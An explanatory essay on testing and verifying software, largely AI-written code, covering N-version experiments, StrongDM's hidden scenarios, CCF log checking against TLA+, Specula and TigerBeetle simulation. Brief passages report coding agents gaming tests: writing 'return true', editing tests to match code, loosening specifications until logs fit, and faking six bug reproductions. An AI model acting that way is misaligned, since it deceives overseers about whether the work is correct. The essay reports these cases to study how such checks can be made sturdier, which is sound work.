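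In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

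Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once.

If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independence predicts that at least two programs fail on the same input with probability

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pᵢ Π(1 − pⱼ)

The first product is the chance that no program fails. The sum is the chance that exactly one fails, so its inner product runs over every program j other than i. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the formula predicts 127 shared failures in a million inputs for the students' programs, but 1,255 occurred.

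Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem, for example at boundary values. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been difficult. Shape of Code adds that the shared specification may also have contributed to the common mistakes.

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), repeated the experiment with AI. Coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the same specification, 23 in each of three languages. In 21 cases the program failed the acceptance test, and the agent got no chance to repair it. Shape of Code gives the number of inputs, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed:

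| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs had fewer shared failures than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust they had about 70 times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, compared with ten times for the students. The counts for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that the same few mistakes occurred in all of them. Asking for a second version in another language would therefore have given little protection.

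Knight and Leveson describe a then-popular argument for writing two versions of critical software. Testers could run both on huge numbers of inputs and accept the output whenever the two agreed, without working out the right answers. This assumes that the two versions fail independently, and a team that trusts AI-written code because it passes AI-written tests makes the same assumption about the code and its tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could confirm independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

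### Whether a different model helps

*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and two colleagues, presents X-PBT, a method that tests AI-written programs against properties written by a language model, after the programs have passed a benchmark's unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs, which solved short Python exercises from the HumanEval and MBPP+ benchmarks, so no lives or money depended on them.

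Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that had passed the unit tests failed a property. The researchers had held back MBPP+'s private tests, and 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that passed those as well still failed a property. Checking properties can therefore be useful even after a program passes a second, hidden set of tests.

Holloway and colleagues had models take turns writing the tests to find out whether they went easier on their own programs. They concluded that this bias did not explain the failure rates. Their result gives little reason to think that switching to another model would make much difference, and it is consistent with the failures shared by agents from five vendors. But they did not count the extra bugs that a second model would find. The evidence from Konstantinou and colleagues for hiding the code from the test writer is stronger than the evidence from Holloway and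 colleagues for using another model.

A manual audit found that 26% of the failures exposed faults in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. A program with the same fault as a reference solution will pass any test whose expected answer came from that solution. The other 74% could be faults in the AI-written programs or false alarms, so the failure rates do not measure how many programs were wrong.

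Properties can also leave out part of what a task requires. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), which tried a similar approach with the older models StarCoder and CodeLlama, found that the extracted properties omitted 9% to 13% of the constraints. If the program ignores the same constraint as the properties, testing it on more generated inputs won't reveal the error.

### Which edge cases each kind of test catches

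Sometimes a test checks the right property, but only on inputs too ordinary to expose a bug. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares property-based tests with example tests, which pair a chosen input with an expected answer. The study used 16 solutions that came with HumanEval and failed on unusual inputs, such as zero or a very large number. People had written these solutions, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the tests.

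Each kind of test caught 11 of the 16 bugs. Nine were the same, so the two kinds together caught 13:

| Caught by | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | |
| Property tests only | 2 | A Fibonacci function too slow to finish for large numbers |
| Example tests only | 2 | A function that treats zero and negative numbers as prime |
| Neither | 3 | A remainder function that is wrong for n = 0 and p = 1 |

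The Fibonacci property required only that the result never be negative, and the function satisfied it. The test caught the bug because its generator tried numbers up to 100 and the function timed out, whereas the examples stopped at 35. In the prime-number case, the generator produced only numbers from 1 up, so the property test could not trigger the fault, while the examples included 0, −1 and −7.

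The remainder function divides 2ⁿ by p and returns the remainder. For n = 0 and p = 1 it returns 1, but the correct answer is 0 because every whole number divides evenly by 1. Neither kind of test tried that pair. In the other two misses, the test inputs were too small.

Sixteen bugs are too few to rank the methods, but the bugs they missed support using both. Before counting, Tanaka and colleagues removed 48 of the 468 examples and 7 of the 146 property tests because they were faulty. Claude had more trouble working out a specific answer than stating a general rule. A team that reads neither the code nor the tests would have kept the faulty tests.

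### Accepting a program without reading it

In March 2026 the programmer Peter Lavigne tried to find out what it would take for him to use AI-generated code in production without reading it. Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) quotes the opening of his post of the same name. He writes that he used to insist on reviewing all AI-generated code line by line, but that after the experiment he insists only on verifying it, which means confirming by any method that it is correct.

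The program was FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that nothing depended on. It returns "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026), a blog post, describes how an agent wrote the program and revised it against constraints Lavigne had set beforehand. Property-based tests checked the program's answers, and mutation testing checked whether those tests caught errors deliberately added to the code. Another check ruled out side effects, meaning anything a function does besides returning its answer, such as writing a file or contacting a server.

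The mutation testing also limits what an agent can add. A machine-written summary of *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* gives the example of a function that doubles a number and also prints debugging text. A mutant that prints something else still doubles the number, so it passes the tests. This shows that no test requires the printed text, and the agent must delete the line that prints it or test that line.

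Properties are easy to get wrong even for FizzBuzz. *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* suggests testing that every multiple of 3 returns "Fizz", but 15 should return "FizzBuzz". That test would reject a correct program and accept one with the same mistake. The blog post also gives a correct property for multiples of 15. No program can satisfy both properties, so running both tests would at least expose the contradiction.

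Lavigne says that setting up the constraints "currently outweighs the cost of just reading the code". He expects setup to take less work as agents and tools improve. FizzBuzz is a poor guide to how much easier setup must become to be worthwhile, because the program takes seconds to read and a few lines of properties describe it completely. A larger program takes more work both to read and to constrain, and the experiment does not show which grows faster.

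### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use which computer systems, so a fault in it could let the wrong person into a customer's systems. The company forbids its AI team to write or review code by hand. Agents write both the code and much of what tests it. The company's chief technology officer describes the method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), and the claims about how well it works are his own.

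McCarthy reports that the agents made little progress without tests and took shortcuts once they had them. One shortcut was to write `return true`. Suppose a function decides whether a user may open a file, and its only test checks that an authorised user can. A function that always returns true passes this test, but it also lets everyone else open the file. An agent that can edit the tests can take another shortcut by changing the test to match the code.

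StrongDM responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often storing them outside the code that the agents work on. An agent without access to a scenario can't edit it or write code that handles only the cases it lists. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data to check that a model has learned more than its training examples. A language model judges the results, and StrongDM uses "satisfaction" to mean the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

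StrongDM runs the scenarios against "digital twins", its copies of services such as Okta, Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands an hour without hitting the real services' limits. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that coding agents built the copies too, mainly from public documentation. An agent that misread Okta's documentation could therefore put the same mistake into both the copy and the product. As a partial safeguard, StrongDM requires the copies to work with widely used client libraries, which developers use to connect to the real services.

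Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team, which he calls expensive but highly effective. He was surprised to see anyone build security software this way, and he doubts the economics. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so the coding and testing agents may miss the same fault. It also warns that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. This applies even to hidden tests. StrongDM's agents revise their code in response to scenario results, so even agents that never see a scenario learn something from each result. After enough rounds, their code may suit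 the scenarios better than it suits customers. Testing once before release on a fresh set of scenarios would give a fairer result. McCarthy's account doesn't include the number of faults that reached customers, so it offers little basis for judging how well the method works.

Maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests, according to a study reported by The Decoder. The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and the maintainers judged them without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also approved only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had in fact accepted, and the researchers adjusted for this. The models are now old, and the result does not directly measure how often agents fit their code to tests, because maintainers can reject a working change for other reasons.

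### An unread parser that helps approve commands

Aaron Stannard's *Software 2.0* gives a better example of unread code in use, because it explains where the code's tests come from. It describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser that works out the structure of commands typed in bash and PowerShell, two languages for controlling a computer. AI agents write the parser, and Stannard rarely reads any of its code. His AI assistant Netclaw, which has thousands of active installations by his count, uses the parser to decide whether a command matches a pattern its user has already approved. If the parser gets the structure wrong, Netclaw may run a command that nobody approved.

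Stannard took thousands of commands from the logs of Netclaw installations, removed private details, and paired each command with its expected structure. After each change, the parser runs through the whole collection in under a minute. When Netclaw misjudges a command in use, that command is added to the collection. The bash inputs therefore come from real use instead of a model's guesses about it. The PowerShell collection is weaker because its commands are synthetic, modelled on the bash ones.

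He gives three reasons why he can leave the agents unattended. The task is narrow, because the parser describes a command's structure and leaves safety decisions to Netclaw. Checking takes little effort, and he gets feedback quickly because he also runs the program that uses the parser. When a command is too complex to analyse, the parser warns Netclaw instead of guessing, so an agent need not invent an answer for every possible command.

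Stannard calls this verification and distinguishes it from testing, which he considers only indicative. But a few thousand commands are still a sample, and he says himself that covering every combination is impossible. Most of them also come from an assistant's ordinary work, and an attacker would choose stranger ones. User feedback is more likely to reveal needless approval requests than wrongly approved commands, which run without a prompt. A fuzzer or property-based test could search for wrongly approved commands, for instance by adding a harmful command to an approved one and checking that Netclaw always asks for approval.

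Stannard does not recommend his practice for most software. He tells developers to read most AI-written code, because ordinary applications hold user data and passwords and connect to other systems in ways that take a lot of work to check.

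## Checking complete execution logs against a specification: Microsoft's CCF

Stannard's logs record which commands people ran. A log can also record what happens inside a program between input and output, so that a checker can compare every step with a specification. Microsoft engineers do this for the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the software behind an Azure service that keeps tamper-proof records. Businesses rely on the service to store digital fingerprints that reveal whether someone has altered a database. People wrote both CCF and its tests.

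An exhaustive trace records everything that happened in one run of a program, while an exhaustive model checker visits every state that a small model of the program can reach. The model has to be small because ten 32-bit variables alone can take 2³²⁰ combinations of values. Neither method covers every run of the real program, because the trace records only one and the model may differ from the program.

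### Recording and replaying one run

The debugger rr, which began at Mozilla as a tool for debugging Firefox, records a run of a Linux program and repeats it exactly. As O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, it doesn't need to store every step, because processors are mostly deterministic. It captures only what could differ next time:

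- the results of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as reading a file
- the exact points at which signals interrupt the program or one thread gives way to another
- the results of the few unpredictable processor instructions, such as reading the processor's clock

This is enough to reproduce the run. The recording and the replay start with the same memory and registers. A deterministic instruction changes them in the same way in both runs, and when an instruction takes in something from outside, rr supplies the recorded value. Memory and registers therefore match after every instruction.

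Interrupting the replay at the right instruction is hard because Intel processors count instructions unreliably. To identify the right point, rr counts conditional branches and combines the count with the contents of the registers. It also runs only one thread at a time, because threads on separate cores could change the same memory in an unpredictable order.

Four of five test workloads, including a set of Firefox tests, took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long when recorded. The fifth, which built a large program with many parallel processes, took almost eight times as long.

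Before rr existed, Sundmark, Thane and colleagues tried replay on an industrial robot controller and a military aircraft radar (*Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, 2003). The 2017 version of rr could not run on ARM processors or with most cloud providers, but rr now supports some newer ARM processors. Researchers still use rr, for example in *OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking the logs of multi-threaded programs. A system that runs inside a simulator doesn't need this kind of recording, because the simulator can repeat a run from its random seed.

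rr leaves the developer to spot the wrong step. CCF's engineers record far less, but they have a specification to compare it with.

### How CCF's engineers check a log

CCF keeps copies of a ledger on several computers, called nodes. One node, the leader, adds entries and sends them to the others, its followers. An entry becomes committed, or final, once more than half of the nodes hold it. If the leader fails, the remaining nodes elect another. Two nodes must never commit different entries at the same position in the ledger.

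The rules for this come from Raft, a published protocol, but Microsoft changed them so much that CCF now runs on an unproven algorithm. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, describe how they checked it. They wrote a specification in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of variables and the steps that may change them. Theirs has 13 variables and 17 kinds of step. They then linked it to the real C++ program:

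1. A test runs several nodes under a driver that fixes the order of events and can delay, reorder or lose messages.
2. Fifteen added log statements record each message and each change of a node's role, along with a few values such as the length of its ledger.
3. A second specification of about 400 lines matches each kind of log line to a permitted step and fills in the logged values.
4. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, searches for a sequence of permitted steps that matches the whole log.
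5. If it finds none, the engineers work out whether the program, the specification or the logging is wrong.

Here is an invented log from five nodes, A to E. A is the leader, and every node starts with seven committed entries.

```
1  A  adds entry 8                     length = 8   committed = 7
2  A  sends entry 8 to B, C, D and E   length = 8   committed = 7
3  B  receives entry 8                 length = 8   committed = 7
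4  B  sends A a receipt for entry 8    length = 8   committed = 7
5  A  receives B's receipt             length = 8   committed = 7
6  A  receives B's receipt             length = 8   committed = 7
7  A  commits entry 8                  length = 8   committed = 8
```

The network delivered B's receipt twice, which the specification allows. TLC tracks which nodes A has recorded as holding entry 8. After line 1 the record contains only A, and after line 5 it contains A and B. Line 6 adds B again, which changes nothing. A needs at least three of the five nodes to commit the entry, but it has only two. The specification therefore permits no step that leads to "committed = 8", and TLC rejects the log at line 7.

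The program had apparently counted receipts instead of nodes. If A and B now failed, the other three could elect a leader that had never received entry 8, and a committed record would be lost. An ordinary test would probably pass, because the entry normally reaches the other nodes a moment later. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mistake in a transaction manager, which counted a resent message twice and committed too early.

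A real log omits most of the program's state. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and T the set of behaviours that fit the log, with any values at all for whatever it omits. The log passes if the two sets overlap:

S ∩ T ≠ ∅

TLC needs to find only one match, so it can follow a single line of possibilities to its end before trying another. For one CCF log, this cut the search from about an hour to less than a second. TLC also fills in events that are missing from the log. CCF's logs don't record lost messages, for example, so the specification lets messages disappear before any step.

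### Six bugs and how they came to light

Howard and colleagues found six serious bugs in CCF's protocol, all before any customer reported one:

| Bug | How the engineers found it |
|---|---|
| While the set of nodes was changing, a node could become leader without all the majorities it needed | Exhaustive model checking |
| A leader could commit entries from an earlier leader too soon | Comparing the code with the specification by hand |
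| A leader could commit entries after a follower's refusal | A rejected log, then simulation of the corrected specification |
| A follower could delete committed entries | Rejected logs from existing tests |
| A follower could confirm entries that might not match the leader's | Log checks during work on the previous bug |
| A departing node could stop too early and leave the network stuck | Simulation of the corrected specification |

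The third bug is the best example of using logs and a model together. For each follower, the leader stores the position of the last entry the follower is known to hold. In the specification, a refusal from the follower left that position unchanged, but a log showed the program lowering it. The engineers changed one line of the specification to match the program. TLC then simulated random runs of the corrected specification and found a sequence of 34 states that broke a main safety rule. No earlier test had tried this sequence. The engineers turned it into a 150-line test, and the real program failed it.

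Existing tests had triggered the bug that deleted committed entries, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. A log check applies the specification at every step instead of only where a programmer has placed an assertion. The engineers had tried a fuzzer on this part of CCF but abandoned the prototype because it rarely produced interesting behaviour.

Adding the log statements and improving the test driver took about a day. Getting most logs to pass took roughly two engineer-months, spread over four months. Much of that time went into improving TLC and working out whether the specification or the program was at fault. A later, simpler specification of what CCF's clients can observe took about a week. Exhaustive checking still took a lot of computing time, and the election bug took 48 hours to find on a 128-core machine. That bug had caused no harm only because operators happened to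 add and remove nodes one at a time.

### AI agents that write the specification

Two engineer-months is too much for most projects, but AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had agents read a system's code, write a TLA+ specification, add the logging, and check the logs and the model. They ran the agents on 48 existing systems, including MongoDB and other databases, and found 249 bugs. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.7 hours. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 68 by publication.

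Model checking exposed 200 of the bugs, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code. The logs mainly helped make the models accurate. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same language model with only the standard TLA+ tools found three. Specula also built models of particular scenarios and checked more rules, so the log checks account for only part of the difference.

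When a log didn't fit, the agents tended to loosen the specification until it did. A specification that lets a node vote for any candidate accepts every election log, but also elections that the real program forbids. Specula therefore model-checks each repaired specification against the safety rules, which a loosened one is likely to break. It also reproduces suspected bugs in the real program. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent faked six of these reproductions by putting illegal states directly into the running system.

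A specification derived from code can repeat the code's mistakes, just as a property taken from code can. *Code Generation Is Solved; Trust Is the Bottleneck* (Dubray, 2026) promotes Polygraph, a tool that has language models write such specifications. In a test with five planted bugs, comparing logs with the derived specification found none, while model checking the same specification against human-written rules found all five. In one billing system, Polygraph also flagged a fault that could charge a customer twice if a payment went through but the processor returned an error. CCF's specification was partly independent of the code because it started from the published one for Raft, so checking logs against it could expose bugs directly.

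### Giving the trace to a model

A trace might also help a language model repair its own code. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain why in terms of information. If a fault is equally likely to be on any of n lines, finding it takes log₂ n bits, or 5 bits for 32 lines. A bare "failed" supplies at most one bit. With L for the faulty line and I for the information that each kind of feedback carries about it,

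I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

because the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict. Without a trace, the model has to work through the run in its head. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets 50 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

The inequality limits how much a trace could help, but a model may benefit less than this limit allows. Adnan and Kuhn tested this with four Qwen2.5 models from 2024. They gave each model up to six more attempts at programming tasks it had still failed after five repairs based on ordinary error messages. In one condition, the model repaired its program with the values from a failing run shown beside each line. In the other, it wrote six new programs without feedback.

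| Benchmark | Failed tasks | Solved with a trace | Solved by starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 | 227 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 | 29 |

With traces, the models solved 299 of 1,014 BigCodeBench tasks, or 29.5%, although the paper's text gives 26.7%. Both figures are higher than the 22.4% from starting again. The advantage was largest for the biggest model, which solved 58 tasks with a trace and 34 without. Resubmissions of identical code also fell from 28% to 8%. When given traces of every failing test, the models solved 261 tasks, fewer than the 299 they solved with a trace of just one.

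LiveCodeBench consists of competition problems. Some of its tests are hidden, so the model gets no trace when it fails them, but traces gave almost no gain on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn think the models had more often misunderstood these problems or chosen the wrong algorithm, although they did not classify the failures. A trace of the infusion routine that mistook the total dose for an hourly dose would be similarly unhelpful, because every line of arithmetic in it would be right.

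Other results are mixed. Adnan and Kuhn report that *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025) found that traces improved repairs in only two of six configurations. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) argues that traces help most with bugs that span several functions, where a model has to follow values from one function to another.

Adnan and Kuhn experimented on AI-written programs that neither lives nor money depended on. They used ordinary tests to judge whether each program was right, and used the traces only to guide repairs. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how well a log check like CCF's would work on code that no one has read.

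### What a log can miss

A passing log is evidence only about what the engineers chose to record from one run. If they had logged only A's steps in the example above and left out the sender of each receipt, TLC could have matched line 6 to a receipt from C, and the log would have passed. Cirstea and colleagues warn that sparse logs can let faulty runs pass like this. Sparse logs also make the search larger. TLC explored 91 states to check one detailed 90-line log, but 557,000 when the log contained only event names.

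Logging can also hide a bug by changing the program's timing. Hackett and colleagues planted a bug that appeared only when the processor reordered certain memory operations. Logging stopped the bug from appearing, even when each thread wrote log entries to its own memory. They spent two and a half days isolating the effect, then caught the bug by recording fewer timestamps. rr would not have helped, because it runs one thread at a time and cannot capture this kind of reordering.

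Full recordings quickly become too large to read. When rr recorded a program copying files, it stored 19 MB of compressed data a second, or about 68 GB an hour. Specula's agents use a debugger that stops at a chosen step and shows the values there, instead of loading whole logs.

Even with a complete log, someone still has to choose the rule to check it against. Model checking took four seconds to find a rare case in which a CCF client reading the ledger misses an entry that is already committed. Microsoft decided this was acceptable for most applications and did not change the program.

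Despite these limits, logs from real use contain inputs that no tester imagined. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a study in which New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found that AI-written code does well in review but causes nearly twice as many critical problems in use as human-written code that a colleague has reviewed. CCF's protocol logs cannot supply inputs from real use, because Microsoft leaves the logging out of production builds to avoid slowing them down.

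*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns recorded failures of AI agents into tests. In one example, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock mistook the dollar amount for a number of shares and sold $190,000 worth. The test replays the model's recorded answer through the current version of the trading code, without calling the model again, and passes only if that code now blocks the sale. Chawla and Koul built all six of their incidents themselves, with simulated models, so they have not yet shown that this works on real failures.

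They also planted 192 small faults in the repaired code. The tests caught 51, including every fault that let the recorded mistake happen again. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because each recording contains a single input and those faults didn't change how the code handled it. A property-based test that varied the recorded input could catch some of them.

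## Finance: simulation testing of the TigerBeetle ledger

Engineers have used deterministic simulation testing on TigerBeetle, a database for financial ledgers, for years. This method can provoke new failures and replay each one exactly, whereas a recording can repeat only a failure that has already happened.

TigerBeetle is an example of a heavily tested financial system, but not of unread AI code, because people write both the database and its tests. According to the company's newsletter *August in TigerLand* (2026), at least one other engineer reviews and understands every line. An automatic check now rejects contributions whose records show that a language model wrote them. A lot of money depends on the database. *September in TigerLand* (2026) reports that the Egyptian investing app Thndr runs on it, and that Mojaloop, the Gates Foundation's payment platform, is moving its central ledger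 to it.

The database stores only accounts and the transfers between them. Each transfer takes an amount from one account and adds the same amount to another. Nobody can edit a transfer, so users correct a mistake by adding another in the opposite direction. As in CCF, several computers, called replicas, each hold a copy of the ledger. One replica, the primary, puts all requests in order, and the others execute them in that order.

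### How the simulator works

TigerBeetle's engineers call their simulator the VOPR, after the computer in the film *WarGames*. TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* explains how it works:

1. The simulator runs several replicas of the real database on one computer, but replaces their clock, network and disk with simulated versions.
2. It takes a seed, a number that determines every random choice in the run.
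3. Simulated clients send several hundred batches of requests.
4. Meanwhile the simulator injects faults. It loses and reorders messages, cuts the network in two, crashes replicas, and corrupts what they read from or write to disk.
5. Assertions in the database and extra checkers in the simulator look for broken rules throughout the run.
6. If any check fails, the developers use the seed and the code version to replay the run.

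Simulated time can pass quickly, and the company estimates that one minute in the VOPR equals days of real use. The simulator also injects faults far more often than they occur in practice. TigerBeetle's *We put a distributed database in the browser* (2023) describes a version that could corrupt up to 8% of reads and 9% of writes on every replica.

The assertions and checkers are the oracles. TigerBeetle's *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) reports more than 6,000 assertions, which stay on in production. If one fails, the replica stops, because the engineers would rather have no answer than a wrong balance. The checkers compare the replicas' data files, which should be identical byte for byte once every replica has caught up. Oracles can also be wrong. TigerBeetle's *February in TigerLand* (2025) mentions VOPR failures in which the database had behaved correctly and the engineers had misunderstood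 their own protocol.

Safety properties forbid something bad, such as losing a transfer, and an assertion can check them at any moment. Liveness properties require something good to happen eventually, such as a reply to every request, and are harder to test. Until 2023 the simulator crashed and restarted replicas at random, so every crashed replica eventually came back. The blog post *Deterministic simulation testing* explains that this hid any bug that appears only when a replica stays down. The engineers therefore added a second phase, which follows a period of random faults. The simulator picks just enough replicas to run the database, repairs them and the links between them, and makes all other faults permanent. It then checks that the chosen replicas finish the remaining work.

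### A seed instead of a stored trace

Let s₀ be the state of the whole simulation at the start, which the seed determines, and let F be the code that carries it from one state to the next. After t steps the state is

sₜ = F(F(… F(s₀) …)), with F applied t times

The seed and the code version alone determine every message, disk write and crash in the run. A developer who has both can recreate any part of the trace, whereas a developer using rr has to store a recording of each run.

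The developer can also wait until a run fails before deciding what to record. A TigerBeetle engineer's post on Scattered Thoughts describes a fuzzer that runs a fast build of the program to get through more seeds. When a seed causes a crash, the engineer reruns it in a slower debugging build to get the details. Extra logging doesn't affect the simulated clock, so it can't hide a bug by changing the timing, as it can in a real multi-threaded program.

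Reliably reproducing a run requires the same code version as well as the same seed, because even a small change to the code can alter the order in which it draws random numbers. A seed is therefore a poor permanent test for a resolved bug, and the engineers also write fixed scenarios for specific cases. A seed also cannot reproduce a failure at a customer's site, where no seed controls the network or the clock.

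Control over timing also helps to find bugs in the first place. In *Why Antithesis?*, a post for Antithesis (2026), a company that sells simulation testing, Hillel Wayne gives an example with two threads. Each one checks whether a counter is zero and, if so, adds one. If both check before either adds, the counter ends at two. The same mistake could let two withdrawals spend the same balance. Wayne ran the program 100,000 times without a failure, then saw eight failures in another six million runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would all pass about 87% of the time:

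(1 − 8/6,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.87

A simulator that chooses the order of events can try the harmful order far more often than a real machine would.

### Jepsen's tests

The simulator leaves out the client libraries and the operating system, so the company added a new set of tests that run on real machines, which it describes in *A Descent Into the Vörtex*. It also paid for an outside examination by Kyle Kingsbury, whose project Jepsen tests databases. Kingsbury ran versions 0.16.11 to 0.16.30 on clusters of three to six computers and reports the results in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (2025).

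Kingsbury combined property-based testing with fault injection. While a generator sent random requests, he killed and paused processes, cut network links, changed the clocks and flipped bits in the data files. In some tests he damaged a different part of the file on each computer, so that at least one computer still had a good copy of every record. TigerBeetle recovered from damage to most parts of the file, but damage to the log of recent requests could permanently disable the whole cluster.

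TigerBeetle promises that its database answers requests as if it handled them one at a time, in an order that agrees with real time. For example, if a transfer finishes before a query begins, the query's answer must reflect the transfer. Every request has a timestamp, so Kingsbury could check this promise in two parts. His checker looked for timestamps that contradicted the order in which requests really finished and began. It also ran the same requests in timestamp order through a model of the database and compared every answer with the model's, including error codes. Kingsbury wrote the model, which is more than 1,600 lines long, from TigerBeetle's documentation.

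He found seven crashes:

| What crashed | Trigger | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| Client, using memory it had not set | Closing or interrupting the client | 0.16.12 |
| Client, along with the whole application | The server ended the session | 0.16.13 |
| Server, on finding a non-zero byte in unused disk space | A flipped bit, then a restart | 0.16.26 |
| Server, on finding an impossible copy number | A flipped bit, then a restart | 0.16.26 |
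| Server, when its data differed from other replicas' | Upgrading while it was catching up | Company issued a warning |
| Server, on finding an unexpected version of the program | Two upgrades in quick succession | 0.16.29 |
| Server, on receiving an outdated type of message | Upgrading | 0.16.29 |

Several of these came from assertions that were too strict. For example, the flipped bit was in unused disk space that held no data, so it was harmless until an assertion stopped the server. The VOPR had missed this bug because it always corrupted whole sectors of the disk. A damaged sector failed its checksum, the replica repaired it, and execution never reached the assertion. The checksum didn't cover the unused bytes, so a single flipped bit there passed the check and triggered the assertion. The engineers changed the VOPR to damage single bytes as well, and it then reproduced the crash. The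 fuzzers missed the three upgrade crashes because none of them tested upgrades from one version to another.

Kingsbury counts only two safety faults. In one, a debugging function that the company had added for his tests returned wrong timestamps, which probably affected no customer. In the other, queries left out transfers.

He lists a third problem as a missing feature, although it could also lose money. TigerBeetle had no documented way to replace a computer whose disk had failed. When he used an undocumented method, one run lost five transfers that the database had already confirmed. Version 0.16.43 added a safe procedure.

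### Transfers that a query left out

In one query, Kingsbury asked for up to nine transfers in ledger 3 with the code 289. The database returned one, but according to his model it should have returned eight more. Queries often returned incomplete results like this on healthy clusters with no injected faults. The money was still in the right accounts, but a bank that used such a query to prepare a customer's statement would have sent an incomplete one.

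The cause lay in how TigerBeetle combines two conditions. For each field, an index lists the timestamps of the transfers with a given value, divided into chunks on disk. Here is an invented example for a query about account 7 and code 289, with a bar between chunks:

```
account 7:   1   4   9  |  12  30  31  |  45  50
code 289:    4  30  45
```

The right answer is 4, 30 and 45, the numbers that appear in both lists. To find them quickly, the database moves through both lists together, skipping forward in whichever list is behind. It starts at 1 in the account list and skips to 4, which is a match. The next entries are 9 in the account list and 30 in the other, so the database must now skip to 30 in the account list.

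Its first chunk contained nothing that high, so the database should have loaded the second. It first checked whether the last entry of the old chunk, 9, was still inside the search range, which was meant to detect the end of the search. But the range now began at 30, so 9 was below the range rather than past its end. The database stopped searching and returned only transfer 4.

The fix in version 0.16.17 separates the two situations. The search now stops if the position is beyond the end of the range, and continues if the range has moved past the position.

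### Why four fuzzers missed it

This result surprised the engineers, who had about 20 fuzzers, four of which ran queries. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* explains why each of the four missed the bug:

| Fuzzer | Why it missed the bug |
|---|---|
| Tree fuzzer | It used only one index |
| Forest fuzzer | It used several indexes but searched one at a time |
| Query fuzzer | It combined indexes, but neither list ever had to skip |
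| VOPR | It combined indexes, but neither list ever had to skip |

The VOPR and the query fuzzer generated data the same way. At the start of a run, the generator prepared a set of numbered queries. Query k was for transfers with the code k, 1,000 × k in one custom field and 1,000,000 × k in another. For each new transfer, the generator picked one of these queries at random and copied all three values from it.

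Suppose it picked query 3 for the transfers at times 2, 5 and 6. The indexes would then contain:

```
code = 3:                 2  5  6
first field = 3,000:      2  5  6
second field = 3,000,000: 2  5  6
```

The lists for any one query were always identical, so neither could get ahead of the other. The database therefore never had to skip, and never reached the faulty check with a shrunken range. No number of seeds would have exposed the bug with this generator.

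This design was sensible because it saved the engineers from writing a second query engine to work out the right answers. Each transfer matched exactly one query, so the fuzzer could keep a count for each query and compare it with the number of results. The dose generator that started from a whole-number rate used the same kind of shortcut, which also removed every input that would have failed.

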